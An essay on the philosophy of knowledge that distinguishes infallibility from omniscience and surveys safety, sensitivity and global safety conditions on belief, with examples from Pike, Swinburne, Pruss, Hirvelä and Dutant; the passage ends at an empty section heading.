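# Specifying reliability as a limit on false belief, without requiring complete knowledge

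## How does being unable to believe a falsehood differ from knowing every truth?

Omniscience is knowing every truth, while infallibility is being unable to believe a falsehood. Both notions developed mostly in the philosophy of religion, where writers describing a perfect knower have often given it both properties. Neither property implies the other, since an infallible being could have no view on most questions, and a being that knows every truth could still have been capable of getting something wrong.

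The difference also matters outside theology. Anyone who relies on a reasoner, such as a doctor, a court or an AI system, has to decide what to demand of it, and no finite reasoner can have complete knowledge of a large subject. If freedom from error required complete knowledge, it would be impossible for a finite reasoner too. The first step is therefore to establish, as a matter of logic, that a reasoner can have either property without the other.

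### Notation

A proposition is something that is true or false, such as that it is raining in Lisbon. p and q stand for propositions, and ¬p is the denial of p. For a given believer S, Bp means that S believes p, and Kp means that S knows p. p → q means "if p, then q", and ∀p means "for every proposition p".

The box □ means "necessarily". Philosophers usually explain it through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The formula □p holds when p is true in all the worlds under consideration, and p is possible when it is true in at least one. *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience* (Grim, 1983) gives a common formal picture of a world as a maximal consistent set of propositions, meaning a consistent set to which no further proposition can be added without contradiction.

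Knowledge here implies truth (Kp → p) and belief (Kp → Bp). Belief includes what a person would affirm if they considered the matter, as well as what they have in mind now. Hunt (1995), in *Does Theological Fatalism Rest on an Equivocation?*, borrows Alvin Goldman's example that you can believe for years that you live at a certain address while thinking about it only now and then.

The phrase "every proposition" is troublesome because, as Grim argued in later work, there may be no set of all truths. Given any set of truths and any truth t, there is a separate truth for each subset about whether t belongs to it. By Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than members, so the original set left some truths out. Alvin Plantinga replied that one can speak of all truths without supposing that they form a set. Nothing below depends on who is right, because the definitions work equally well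 over a limited domain of propositions, so long as the domain contains the denial of everything in it.

### The definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* sets out three versions of the standard definition. S is omniscient if and only if:

- D1: for every p, if p is true then S knows p.
- D2: for every p, if p is true then S knows p, and for every q, if q is false then S knows that q is false.
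- D3: for every p, if p is true then S knows p, and there is no false q that S believes.

D2 adds nothing to D1. If q is false, then it is true that q is false, and D1 already requires S to know that. D3 adds something only if S can contradict itself. Grim pointed out that a being could know every truth and still hold any number of false beliefs, as long as it also believed the true denial of each one. It would even know that it was contradicting itself, since that would be one of the truths. Ruling this out requires assuming that S never believes the denial of something it knows. Graham Oppy holds that no knower could believe such a denial. That seems right for a divine mind but more doubtful for people, who sometimes hold on to a belief after learning that it is false.

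Infallibility has a different shape:

□∀p(Bp → p)

S is an infallible believer if, necessarily, for every p, if S believes p then p is true. A single belief can also be infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, to believe p infallibly is to believe p when it is not possible that one believes p and p is false. This condition is easy to satisfy. A pupil who decides by coin toss that 91 is not prime believes it infallibly, because 91 could not have been prime. But the pupil is not an infallible believer, since the coin could have landed the other way and led to a false belief.

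The box in the formula is essential. Hunt writes the two parts of the traditional conception as separate conditions, one requiring that an omniscient being know whatever is true and the other that whatever it believes be true. Without a box, the second condition asks only for inerrancy, meaning that S has no false beliefs as things stand. A careful person might manage that for an afternoon. Infallibility is a modal constraint: it concerns what S would believe in other possible situations as well as what S believes in this one. (Epistemologists also study weaker modal constraints, called safety and sensitivity, which look at only some of those situations.)

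Adding a necessity operator to the front of D1 gives essential omniscience, □∀p(p → Kp), which says that S knows every truth and could not have failed to. (If S might not have existed, the relevant worlds are those in which S exists.) Essential omniscience entails infallibility. If S believed a falsehood p in some world, ¬p would be true there, so S would know ¬p while believing p, violating consistency. Infallibility does not entail essential omniscience, however, and merely being omniscient in the actual world does not entail infallibility.

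### A model with four worlds

A small example proves both negative claims. Suppose there are only two facts, whether it is raining and whether a certain lamp is on, which gives four possible worlds. Ada can hear the rain but cannot see the lamp, and she never has an opinion about it. Ben can see both, but on a dry night with the lamp off, moonlight on the glass looks to him exactly like lamplight.

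| World | Facts | Ada believes | Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | rain, lamp on | rain | rain, lamp on |
| 2 | rain, lamp off | rain | rain, lamp off |
| 3 | dry, lamp on | dry | dry, lamp on |
| 4 | dry, lamp off | dry | dry, lamp on |

Ada is infallible in this model because no entry in her column is false in its own row. She is also ignorant in every row, since she never knows whether the lamp is on. Ben has the whole truth in the actual world, but he is not infallible, because in world 4 he believes that the lamp is on when it is off.

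Counting shows how large the differences are. In a model this simple, we can identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true, so there are sixteen propositions, eight of them true in world 1. Suppose Ada and Ben both draw all the consequences of what they see. In world 1 Ben believes all eight truths. Ada believes four: that it is raining, that it is raining or the lamp is on, that it is raining or the lamp is off, and the trivial proposition, which is true in every world. The other four truths depend on whether the lamp is on, so she has no opinion on them. In world 4 Ben again has eight beliefs, but four are false.

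A philosopher who thinks that knowledge requires the impossibility of error will deny that Ben knows the lamp is lit in world 1, since moonlight could have fooled him, and will therefore deny that he is omniscient even there. On most accounts of knowledge, which are more lenient, a man with good eyes who looks at a lit lamp on a wet night knows that it is lit. Even on the strict view, Ben believes every truth and no falsehood in world 1, which is enough to separate complete true belief from infallibility. Neither of them makes a mistake in the actual world, and their reliability differs only in worlds 2 to 4.

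### What happens when the believer must have an opinion

Ada avoids error about the lamp by having no view on it. An opinionated believer doesn't have that option. A believer is opinionated over a domain if, for every proposition in the domain, it believes either that proposition or its denial. An infallible believer that is opinionated over a domain therefore believes every truth in it.

The proof takes four lines.

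1. Suppose that p is a truth in the domain and that S does not believe p.
2. S is opinionated, so S believes ¬p.
3. S is infallible, so ¬p is true.
4. But p is true, and p and ¬p cannot both be true. So S does believe p after all.

The argument applies in any world where S is opinionated, meaning that S has an opinion on everything in the domain. If S is opinionated in every world, then S believes every truth in the domain in every world, and falls short of essential omniscience over that domain only if some of these true beliefs are not knowledge.

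If an infallible believer does not believe a truth p, it must have suspended judgement, believing neither p nor ¬p. The sixteen propositions of the model form eight pairs, each made up of a proposition and its denial. Ada has settled four pairs and left four open, and she is missing four truths. On the ordinary assumption that one member of each pair is true, a believer without errors misses one truth for each pair it leaves open.

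Requiring a reasoner to make no errors and also to answer every question in some field amounts to requiring the complete truth about that field. The ban on errors is less demanding than that only if the reasoner may decline to answer. But a reasoner with no beliefs at all would then also pass, and ruling that out takes a further requirement.

### From true belief to knowledge

The derivation establishes belief in every truth, whereas omniscience requires knowledge of it. Grim considers defining an omniscient being as one that believes all and only truths, but rejects the definition because such a being might have got its beliefs from rumour and kept them on a whim. Also requiring the beliefs to be justified is not enough. In Edmund Gettier's well-known example, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has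 no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but few would say that he knows it. Grim settles on a definition that requires every belief of an omniscient being to be knowledge.

Smith lacks some protection against luck. In a discussion of omniscience, the philosopher Robert Bass says that someone who knows something is not right by accident. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. Plantinga appeals to faculties working properly in the circumstances for which they were designed, while Timothy Williamson takes knowledge to be basic and declines to analyse it into belief plus other ingredients.

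Infallibility comes close to supplying the missing protection, since an infallible believer could not have been wrong, but necessary truths are again a problem. Imagine someone whose only beliefs, in every possible world, are theorems of arithmetic that a quirk of the brain plants there at random. This person could not believe a falsehood, but has no grasp of why any of the theorems is true, so it would be hard to call these beliefs knowledge. Getting from infallibility to omniscience over a domain therefore takes two further steps: the believer must have an opinion on everything in the domain, and must hold each opinion in whatever way knowledge requires.

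### Consequences the believer never draws

Ada and Ben drew all the consequences of what they saw. Real believers don't, and one might worry that infallibility secretly requires it.

Logical omniscience is the property of believing everything that follows from what one believes. The standard formal treatment of belief implies it. That treatment models belief as a kind of necessity, on which S believes p when p is true in every world compatible with S's beliefs. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is, so S believes q as well. In *Avoiding Omnidoxasticity in Logics of Belief*, O'Hara, Reichgelt and Shadbolt (1995) responded to MacPherson, who thought this idealisation made the whole approach unworkable. They agreed that the logics of belief then used in artificial intelligence shared the flaw. But AI systems are finite and cannot believe all the consequences of their beliefs,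 so they proposed using that limit to build workable models of fallible belief.

Infallibility does not require believing everything that one's beliefs entail. If an infallible believer S believes p, and p entails q, then p and q are both true, even if S has never noticed the entailment. S remains infallible whether or not it comes to believe q, because that belief would be true. Ada would likewise remain infallible if her only belief were that it is raining (or that it is dry, whichever is true). Losing beliefs never makes an infallible believer fallible, but an omniscient being that lost any item of knowledge would no longer be omniscient.

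The four-world model slightly understates this difference. If propositions are sets of worlds, then all necessary truths are the same proposition, the one true in every world, so anyone who believes that two and two make four also believes every theorem of number theory, however hard. Describing a believer who is ignorant of such a theorem requires finer distinctions, such as treating the objects of belief as sentences. The definition of infallibility stays the same.

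An infallible believer does get one logical virtue for free. Its beliefs are all true together, so they cannot contradict one another.

### Two places for "necessarily"

A common confusion makes infallibility look far more demanding than it is. Compare:

- □(Bp → p): necessarily, if S believes p, then p is true.
- Bp → □p: if S believes p, then p is necessarily true.

An infallible being cannot hold a false belief, but what it believes need not be a necessary truth. In world 1, Ada believes that it is raining, and there is no world in which she believes this falsely. Rain is still not necessary, because worlds 3 and 4 are dry. If infallibility required every belief to be a necessary truth, an infallible being could have no beliefs about the weather.

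The distinction goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to answer an old argument about divine foreknowledge. According to the argument, if God foreknows that someone will do something, then it is necessary that the person will do it, and since what is necessary is not free, nobody freely does what God foreknows. Aquinas separated the necessity of the consequence, which applies to the whole conditional, from the necessity of the consequent, which applies only to its second half. If the whole conditional is necessary, the first premise is true but the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion would follow if the person's action were itself necessary, but that reading makes the premise false, because God knows many things that might have been otherwise.

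Nelson Pike revived the problem in 1965 with an argument that avoids this confusion. Suppose that eighty years ago God believed that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow. That belief is in the past, and nobody can change the past. If God is infallible, the belief entails that Jones will mow. If nobody can change a fact, and that fact entails a further contingent fact, it seems that nobody can change the further fact either. So Jones cannot refrain, and does not mow freely. Philosophers have attacked each step, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges none of the attacks entirely convincing. The argument depends largely on infallibility, because a past belief that was merely true would not have entailed anything about the lawn.

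### Swinburne's restricted omniscience

One can answer this argument by giving up human freedom, infallibility, or complete knowledge. In *The Coherence of Theism*, Richard Swinburne gives up complete knowledge. He starts from a version of D1 and ends with what he calls an "attenuated" definition, on which an omniscient being knows, at any given time, those truths that it is logically possible for it to know then without the possibility of error. Such a being need not know what people will freely do tomorrow.

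For this to work, Swinburne's God must have no beliefs about future free actions. If God believed that Jones would mow, even on excellent evidence and without claiming to know it, Jones might still not mow, and God would then have been wrong. T. J. Mawson also recommends a policy like Ada's with the lamp to theists who think that God exists in time. He suggests they say that God suspends judgement about what will actually happen and knows only how probable the various futures are.

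Peter Geach offered a different solution, holding that there is no future to be known apart from present trends and tendencies. If there is no truth yet about whether Jones will mow, a God who suspends judgement misses no truth, and D1 needs no revision.

Critics have raised two objections to restricted definitions. *The Coherence of Theism*, an essay on the Christian website bethinking (not Swinburne's book of the same title), argues that it is unclear what a proposition needs, beyond being true, to be knowable. According to the essay, the revisionists reason that nobody can know a future contingent truth because anything known would no longer be contingent. That reasoning does put "necessarily" in the wrong place, but a defender of Swinburne can appeal to Pike's argument, which does not make that mistake.

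The second objection is more serious. Pruss (2010), in *From restricted to full omniscience*, argues that a being that knows every knowable truth, and whose knowledge is closed under logic, must know every truth. He is arguing against Peter van Inwagen's version of the restriction. The reasoning can be reconstructed using a disjunction of a kind that Pruss discusses. Suppose that Jones will mow tomorrow, that God cannot know this today, and that it did not rain this morning. Then the proposition that Jones will mow tomorrow or it rained this morning is true, because Jones will mow. God could have known this proposition, because if it had rained, God would have known that it rained. It is therefore a knowable truth, and the restricted definition requires God to know it. God also knows that it did not rain, and together these entail that Jones will mow, so God knows that too.

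Defenders reply that this objection misstates the restriction. *Restricted Omniscience and Ways of Knowing* proposes defining the view by ways of knowing instead of logical possibilities, and *God's propositional omniscience* also argues that Pruss has misconstrued the thesis. The first reply looks promising for the example, because God could have known the disjunction by knowing that it was raining, and that way of knowing it is unavailable on a dry morning.

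Whether or not these repairs succeed, the collapse depends on the premise that God must know every truth of a certain sort, and an unwanted truth is then included among them. Infallibility does not include that premise, so a being required only never to believe a falsehood need not believe the disjunction about Jones and the rain.

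## Which possible errors must be ruled out, and for which ways of forming beliefs?

An infallible believer has no false beliefs in any possible world. This is a very strong demand for ordinary matters, because nearly every belief about one's surroundings is false in some world, however outlandish, where everything looks the same. Epistemologists have developed weaker constraints that rule out error in only some worlds. They were trying to explain how knowledge differs from a lucky guess, but the constraints can serve as requirements on a reasoner whether or not that explanation succeeds.

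### Four constraints on a single belief

Sensitivity and safety use the counterfactual conditional A □→ C, which means "if A were true, C would be true". On David Lewis's standard account, the conditional is true when C is true in the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) that are most like the actual world.

| Constraint on S's belief that p | Formula | Where S must avoid error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bp → p | the actual world |
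| Sensitivity | ¬p □→ ¬Bp | the nearest worlds where p is false |
| Safety | Bp □→ p | nearby worlds where S believes p |
| Infallibility | □(Bp → p) | every world |

Some writers call a person "infallible" if all their beliefs are true, even if those beliefs could have been false. Rönnedal (2022), in *The Paradox of Infallibility*, counts x as infallible when, for every proposition A, if x believes A then A. The necessity operator in his formula, □∀x(Ix ≡ ∀A(BxA → A)), applies to the whole definition and not to the link between belief and truth, so he defines only inerrancy.

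Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition in 1981. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, S knows p by method M only if, had p been false, S would not have believed p by M. Nozick included the method because of cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well, and she would still have believed it, but on their word rather than by looking at him.

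Ernest Sosa reversed the conditional, requiring that S would believe p only if p were so. If Lewis's account is applied strictly, every true belief meets this condition, because the world most like the actual one where S believes p is the actual world itself, where p is true. Defenders of safety therefore consider other nearby worlds as well. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, starts from a version that considers the nearby worlds where S believes p by the method S actually uses. The belief is safe if p is true in most of those worlds and in all of the very closest ones.

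An infallible belief is both sensitive and safe, and a belief with either of those properties is true. Neither sensitivity nor safety implies the other, although they look like contrapositives. "If Bp then p" is normally equivalent to "if not p then not Bp", and the two remain equivalent with a box in front of each. Counterfactuals need not be equivalent to their contrapositives, because the "if" part determines which worlds matter. Safety depends on the nearby worlds where S believes p, while sensitivity depends on the nearest worlds where p is false, however distant those are.

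Ben, from the four-world model, has a belief that is sensitive but unsafe. It is raining, the lamp is on, and he believes it is on. If the nearest worlds are those that differ in the fewest facts, the nearest world where the lamp is off is world 2. It is still raining there and Ben can see that the lamp is off, so his belief is sensitive. But if it could easily have been a dry night with the lamp off, world 4 is also nearby, and his belief is unsafe because in that world the moonlight makes him think the lamp is on.

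The usual example of a safe but insensitive belief is that one is not a brain in a vat whose experiences come from a computer. If nobody can build such a thing, the belief is safe because it is true in every nearby world. But a brain in a vat would believe it too, so it is insensitive.

Sensitivity has an awkward consequence in the same example. If a woman with hands had lost them in an accident, she would have noticed, so her belief that she has hands is sensitive. Her belief that she is not a handless brain in a vat is insensitive, even though it obviously follows from her having hands. A sensitivity requirement would therefore allow the first belief and rule out the second. Safety is better suited to a limit on false belief, because if a proposition is true throughout a neighbourhood, whatever follows from it is also true throughout that neighbourhood.

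### A clock, a barn and a lottery ticket

Bertrand Russell described someone who gets the time from a stopped clock. Suppose the clock stopped at 8:22 last night, and a passer-by glances at it at 8:22 this morning. Her belief that it is 8:22 is true, but it is not sensitive, because if she had looked at 8:23 she would still have believed it was 8:22. It is also not safe, because she could easily have come by a minute later.

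Fake-barn cases are harder because the verdict can depend on how the belief is worded. Barney drives through a district full of barn façades that look real from the road, stops in front of the one real barn, and believes that he is looking at a barn. He could easily have stopped one field further on and formed the same belief falsely, so it is unsafe. It is also insensitive if he would have been facing a façade had the barn not been there. But suppose Barney instead believes of this particular building that it is a barn. A solid old barn could not easily have been a façade, so he is right in every nearby world where he believes this of that building, and the belief counts as safe. Barney's danger of making a mistake is the same on either wording, so something is wrong with a constraint that gives the two wordings different verdicts.

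Suppose a man holds one of a million lottery tickets and believes, before the draw, that it will lose. If it does lose, his belief is true but insensitive, because he would have believed the same of a winning ticket. Whether the belief is safe depends on which worlds the definition covers and how much error it tolerates. His ticket loses in most nearby worlds, so his belief is safe if the definition requires truth only in most of them. But the ticket would have won if a few balls had rolled differently, and a world with that small difference seems as close as any. If safety requires truth in all of the closest worlds, his belief is unsafe.

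### Errors that are unlikely and errors that are near

The chance that the ticket holder is wrong is one in a million, lower than the chance of error in most beliefs that people confidently call knowledge. A low probability of error therefore differs from the absence of a nearby error, and the difference becomes important when beliefs accumulate. If someone holds a thousand independent beliefs, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. But if each belief is true in every nearby world, so is their conjunction, however many beliefs there are.

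Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds for this reason that safety is modal in structure and not probabilistic. He accepts the surprising consequence that people can know some objectively improbable truths. The guarantee does not survive if "every nearby world" becomes "most nearby worlds". For each ticket, the proposition that it will lose is true in nearly all the worlds where the draw comes out differently, but there is no world where they all lose. (Counting errors in a sample measures frequency, so it does not directly establish that there are no nearby errors.)

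*How to be an Infallibilist* (Dutant, 2016) uses two bets at nearly the same odds to show a problem with the convenient rule that any outcome with a real chance of happening counts as nearby. One bet concerns a lottery with a little over a million tickets. The other concerns twenty fair coins, which have a one in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of all landing heads. Many people would say that nobody can know that a given ticket will lose, but that one can know that the coins will not all land heads.

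Dutant argues for both verdicts. If someone could know that a given losing ticket will lose, then by symmetry they could know this of every losing ticket, and could work out the winner before the draw. But many ordinary events resemble the coins. Milk poured into tea spreads out because of a vast number of small collisions, which have a tiny chance of leaving it in a lump. If that chance prevents us from knowing that the milk will mix, similar chances prevent us from knowing most of what we think we know about the world.

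His solution is to compare beliefs instead of probabilities. Suppose about half the coins land heads. A belief formed in that situation closely resembles one formed when a single coin lands differently, but is quite unlike one formed when all twenty land heads. By contrast, the beliefs that a given ticket will lose all resemble each other equally, including the false one about the winning ticket. Dutant later adds that the relevant alternatives must be at least as normal as the actual situation, so a mixed outcome counts as an alternative to twenty heads but not the other way round.

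This makes the result depend on how the outcomes are described. Dutant imagines putting coloured stickers on the coins, in a million shades, so that every possible outcome has all twenty coins showing one shade. Twenty heads is then no more special than any other outcome, and he denies that one could know of any given shade that it will not come up, even though the coins and the chances are the same as before. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that no current account of safety, including those that appeal to normality, explains both lotteries and ordinary inductive knowledge.

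Other definitions of closeness also have problems. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, which summarises work by the philosopher John Hawthorne, discusses counting a possibility as close if it has a non-negligible objective chance. Beliefs about the past then become trivially safe, because the chances are already settled, while beliefs about the future become too risky. Disagreement over how to define closeness is a serious obstacle for a theory of knowledge. Someone writing a requirement can avoid it by listing the conditions in which errors must not happen, but then has to defend the list on other grounds, such as how bad an error would be in each condition.

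### Propositions that could not have been false

The pupil who decided by coin toss that 91 is not prime passes all four tests, even though tossing a coin is an unreliable way to settle mathematical questions. A constraint applied to one proposition at a time cannot rule out this method when the proposition is a necessary truth.

In Hirvelä's example, Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that generates answers at random. It displays 156, which is correct. Her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, but the calculator could easily have displayed 146, and she would have believed that instead.

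Duncan Pritchard at first responded by limiting his account to contingent truths, those that could have been false. Hirvelä answers with a case from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Because of how the frogs evolved, all those that could easily have been there are green, so there is no nearby world where his belief is false. His belief is still only contingently true, and he can't tell green from red. The problem arises whenever a proposition is true throughout the chosen range of worlds, whether or not it is also true outside that range.

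The bad method doesn't have to be random, either. Dutant describes someone who tests whether a number above 20 is prime by adding its digits and checking the sum against a correct list of primes below 20. This method correctly classifies 47 as prime, because 4 + 7 = 11, which is prime. It also wrongly classifies 49 as prime, because 4 + 9 = 13. The person's belief that 47 is prime could not have been false, but the same method also produces false beliefs.

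The repair is to quantify over everything that the method could have delivered. Writing B_M q for "S believes q by method M", the constraint becomes:

in every nearby world, for every q, B_M q → q

Philosophers call this global safety. It rules out the coin toss, which could have produced the belief that 91 is prime, as well as Paige's calculator and the digit sums. It also gives a consistent result for Barney. He could easily have formed a false belief about another building by looking at it from the road in the same way, and it no longer matters whether he would have been believing the same proposition.

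A person whose brain makes them believe theorems at random still satisfies global safety. To serve as an account of knowledge, global safety needs a further condition that excludes this case, but a limit on false belief should allow it, because the mechanism never produces a false belief.

Defenders of global safety disagree about how much "every q" should cover. Pritchard's later version covers every belief that S forms on the same basis. Williamson requires truth only for propositions close to p, believed on a basis close to the actual one. Hirvelä objects that it is unclear what "close" could mean here. If close propositions are those that the same sentence could express, or those that are true in nearby worlds, then 12 × 13 = 146 is not close to 12 × 13 = 156, and Paige's belief again counts as safe.

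Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, suggests a more definite limit, on which a belief is safe if its holder could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Hirvelä adopts a similar restriction, for a good reason. Suppose that Barney, among the façades, looks at a rock and correctly believes that it is a rock. His eyesight could easily have given him a false belief about a barn. If that possible error counted against his belief about the rock, he would not know that it is a rock.

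However, a question can be defined too narrowly. Suppose Sofia points to a real apple in a bowl where all the other fruits are convincing plastic replicas. She could easily have got a false answer by pointing at something else if she is asking what is in the bowl, but not if she is asking only whether it contains any apples. Hirvelä accepts that the verdict may change with the question, and offers only rough guidelines for telling which question someone is asking.

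Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, thinks the whole approach is too restrictive. One of his objections concerns methods with only one possible output, which cannot give the agent knowledge of any similar proposition. Another concerns pairs of similar beliefs, one fine-grained and unsafe, the other with looser truth conditions. Someone who looks at a crowd and estimates that it has 212 people may well be wrong, but it would be strange to count this against her belief that there are more than fifty. A requirement can allow for this by covering rough estimates but not exact counts.

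### What counts as the same method

Global safety depends on knowing which beliefs come from the same method. Process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs, has long faced a similar difficulty. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The sequence of events from light on the leaves to activity in her brain happens only once, and only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate. But the sequence belongs to countless types, some very reliable and some not, including seeing, identifying trees, judging by the shape of a leaf, and identifying a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction (the window pane).

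Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must pick out the relevant type by a principle instead of case by case, its verdicts must match plausible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and it must not bring in some other theory under a new name. Someone could, for example, recognise only two types of process, believing on good evidence and believing on bad evidence. That might give sensible results, but the quality of the evidence, rather than the reliability of the process, would explain why beliefs are justified.

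Conee and Feldman argue that everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a glance is enough to establish that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. William Alston hoped that psychology would identify the one function at work when someone forms a belief. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pot of water boils at sea level, it is physically accurate to describe the event as water boiling at that pressure, as water boiling, or as a liquid boiling. Smith's judgement can likewise have several accurate psychological descriptions at different levels of generality.

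The narrowest types of process cause a problem for global safety. If two beliefs come from the same type only when every cause inside the believer is the same, each type will normally produce just one belief. Considering every belief a method could produce then makes no difference, so every process that leads to a theorem counts as perfectly reliable, and the coin toss passes again.

Under narrow types, nonsensical reasoning can also count as reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly that edge, the narrow process from that appearance to that conclusion never produces a false belief. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

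Hirvelä replies that a theory of knowledge does not need a rule for sorting all methods, because only beliefs that come from a real competence can be knowledge. He proposes that two such beliefs share a method only if the competences behind them are equally reliable over the same field and range of circumstances, use the same faculty, and would each be reliable in the circumstances where the other operated. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog, though he would also have taken a wolf for a dog. On Hirvelä's proposal, the wolf's pointed ears and larger size would put Oscar in different circumstances, so that possible mistake does not count against his knowing that the dachshund is a dog.

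A lot depends here on what counts as "circumstances". The look of the animal is part of Oscar's circumstances, but the broken mechanism is not part of Paige's, because Hirvelä wants her to be using the same method as someone with a working calculator. Both decisions are sensible, but it is hard to see how someone could have written a rule that gives both without already knowing the answers.

Others have tried to identify the method by what the believer does. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* proposes that the relevant type depends on how the agent forms her degree of confidence in the proposition. Michael Bishop argues instead that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem, so reliabilists have no special reason to worry. Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* with a version that is specific to process reliabilism.

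Writing a requirement avoids part of the difficulty, because the writer can stipulate the method. Conee and Feldman, by contrast, ask which type of process determines whether Smith's belief is justified, and that question is supposed to have an answer already. But the stipulated method has to match what people will actually rely on. Tom has a box of thermometers, only one of which works, and he happens to pick that one. Reading that particular thermometer produces no errors, while taking a thermometer from the box and reading it produces many. Tom can't tell the thermometers apart, so he needs a guarantee that covers picking any of them from the box, and no such guarantee is available.

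It can also be unclear how much of the surroundings to count as part of a method. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man who drinks pure water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows it is pure. Williamson agrees, because the process behind the belief would have been different enough in the bad case to be a different basis. Hirvelä counts the method as the same in both cases and concludes that the belief is unsafe. Hirvelä's answer is more useful to someone who has to decide whether to drink from glasses on that table.

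### Beliefs that make themselves true

The difficulty so far has been that a bad method can produce a belief that could not have been false. Willard-Kyle (2021), in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, argues that some beliefs are objectionable even when the believer knows she could not be wrong. He rejects the principle that a person may believe a proposition whenever she knows that she could not believe it falsely.

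Descartes famously supported the principle, noting that he could not be mistaken in believing that he existed. It also explains a stranger case, in which a friendly demon guarantees that a coin will land whichever way you believe it will. You have no evidence for heads or tails, but since you know you will be right, it seems permissible to believe either.

For a counterexample, Willard-Kyle coins the term "besmirched" for a belief that has anything epistemically wrong with it. Suppose someone has a perfectly good belief that r and wonders whether to also believe that this belief is besmirched.

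1. Thinking badly of one's own belief while continuing to hold it puts it under at least a slight strain.
2. Any strain is enough to besmirch a belief.
3. So, necessarily, if she believes that her belief that r is besmirched, then it is.
4. She therefore cannot believe this falsely, and can work out that she cannot.
5. But she has no reason to think that anything is wrong with her belief that r, and she would be damaging it for nothing.

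She should therefore not believe it, and the principle is false. Critics are most likely to attack the first step. They could hold that what we think about our beliefs has no effect on how good they are. Willard-Kyle finds this too extreme, and points out that even philosophers who think a person can know p despite strong evidence that she does not know it still criticise her as unreasonable. Critics could also say that the damage is to her beliefs as a whole and not to the belief that r, but Willard-Kyle can then restate the example in terms of her whole system of beliefs.

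He also considers repairs to the principle. It could exclude beliefs whose truth depends on someone's holding them, but this would exclude both the demon's coin and "I am thinking", which Descartes wanted to keep. It could instead apply only when the opposite belief would be false if the believer held it. This keeps "I exist" but again excludes the coin, because whichever belief one held about the coin would be true.

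None of this undermines a ban on false belief, since Willard-Kyle's argument is about what one is permitted to believe, and the besmirching belief is true. But the argument does show that such a ban should not become an instruction to believe whatever one could not be wrong about. Self-fulfilling beliefs also let a reasoner meet the ban without tracking the facts. If an analyst is so influential that depositors empty any bank whose collapse she predicts, her predictions of collapse cannot be false, but nobody would want to rely on her to find out which banks are sound. A requirement could leave out propositions whose truth depends on the reasoner's own opinion. It would then give no assurance about "I am thinking", which is a real drawback for a theory of permissible belief but a very small one for a requirement on a reasoner.

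### Whether safety amounts to infallibility

Most epistemologists call themselves fallibilists, and think that if knowledge required infallibility we would know almost nothing. Dutant argues that they have misidentified the cause of this sceptical conclusion. He begins with a general form of safety, on which S knows p only if S's belief is sufficiently unlike any false belief in the respects that matter to knowledge. He calls beliefs that are alike in those respects peers. For example, someone might judge correctly by eye that a pen is less than two inches long, but would have judged the same of a pen a tenth of an inch longer that was over two inches. Their belief has a false peer, so they do not know.

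Dutant argues that this requirement already amounts to infallibility. Suppose knowledge were truth plus some property J that false beliefs can also have, such as being well supported. Then someone could have a false belief that p which has J. Someone else could believe "p or q" in the same way, where q happens to be true for unrelated reasons, as in Gettier's example about the Ford and Barcelona. Her belief is true and has J, but it is a peer of a false belief, so it is not knowledge. Knowledge must therefore involve a property, beyond truth, that no false belief could have. Dutant thinks a belief with such a property deserves to be called infallible.

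Scepticism follows only if we also assume that beliefs that are alike from the inside are always peers. Ordinary people would then know next to nothing, because the victim of Descartes's demon has the same inner life as they do, and nearly all of the victim's beliefs about the world are false. Dutant rejects this assumption because the victim's beliefs have quite different causes and arise in quite different circumstances. He points out that two beliefs formed on the same Tuesday are also alike in one respect, but nobody thinks that a false belief formed on a Tuesday casts doubt on the others.

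Davis (2023), in *A Safe Road to Infallibilism?*, replies that Dutant's safety condition is either trivial or unsound. He revisits the barn, lottery and coin cases, and argues that a strict fallibilist can allow for certainty without accepting infallibilism. The charge of triviality has some force, because Dutant uses judgements about knowledge to decide which beliefs are peers. If someone produces a case of knowledge with a seemingly similar false belief nearby, Dutant can reply that the two beliefs are not similar in the relevant way.

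Dutant anticipates the charge of circularity. He notes that standard epistemic logic is just as circular, since it explains knowledge as truth in all the worlds compatible with what one knows, yet it has substantial consequences, such as logical omniscience. His own account would also be in trouble if the only similarity relation that fitted the facts about knowledge turned out to be gerrymandered. This seems a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is less help to someone setting a requirement, who would have to know whether a reasoner has knowledge before deciding which of its possible errors count.

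Much of the remaining disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "infallible." Dutant reaches infallibility by rethinking which errors are relevant. Climenhaga reaches it by maximizing safety. In *How Infallibilists Can Have It All*, he argues that if a theory requires the maximal degree of safety, people know exactly those propositions that are certain for them. The word "infallible" on its own does not distinguish between these very different standards.

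### A requirement with three parameters

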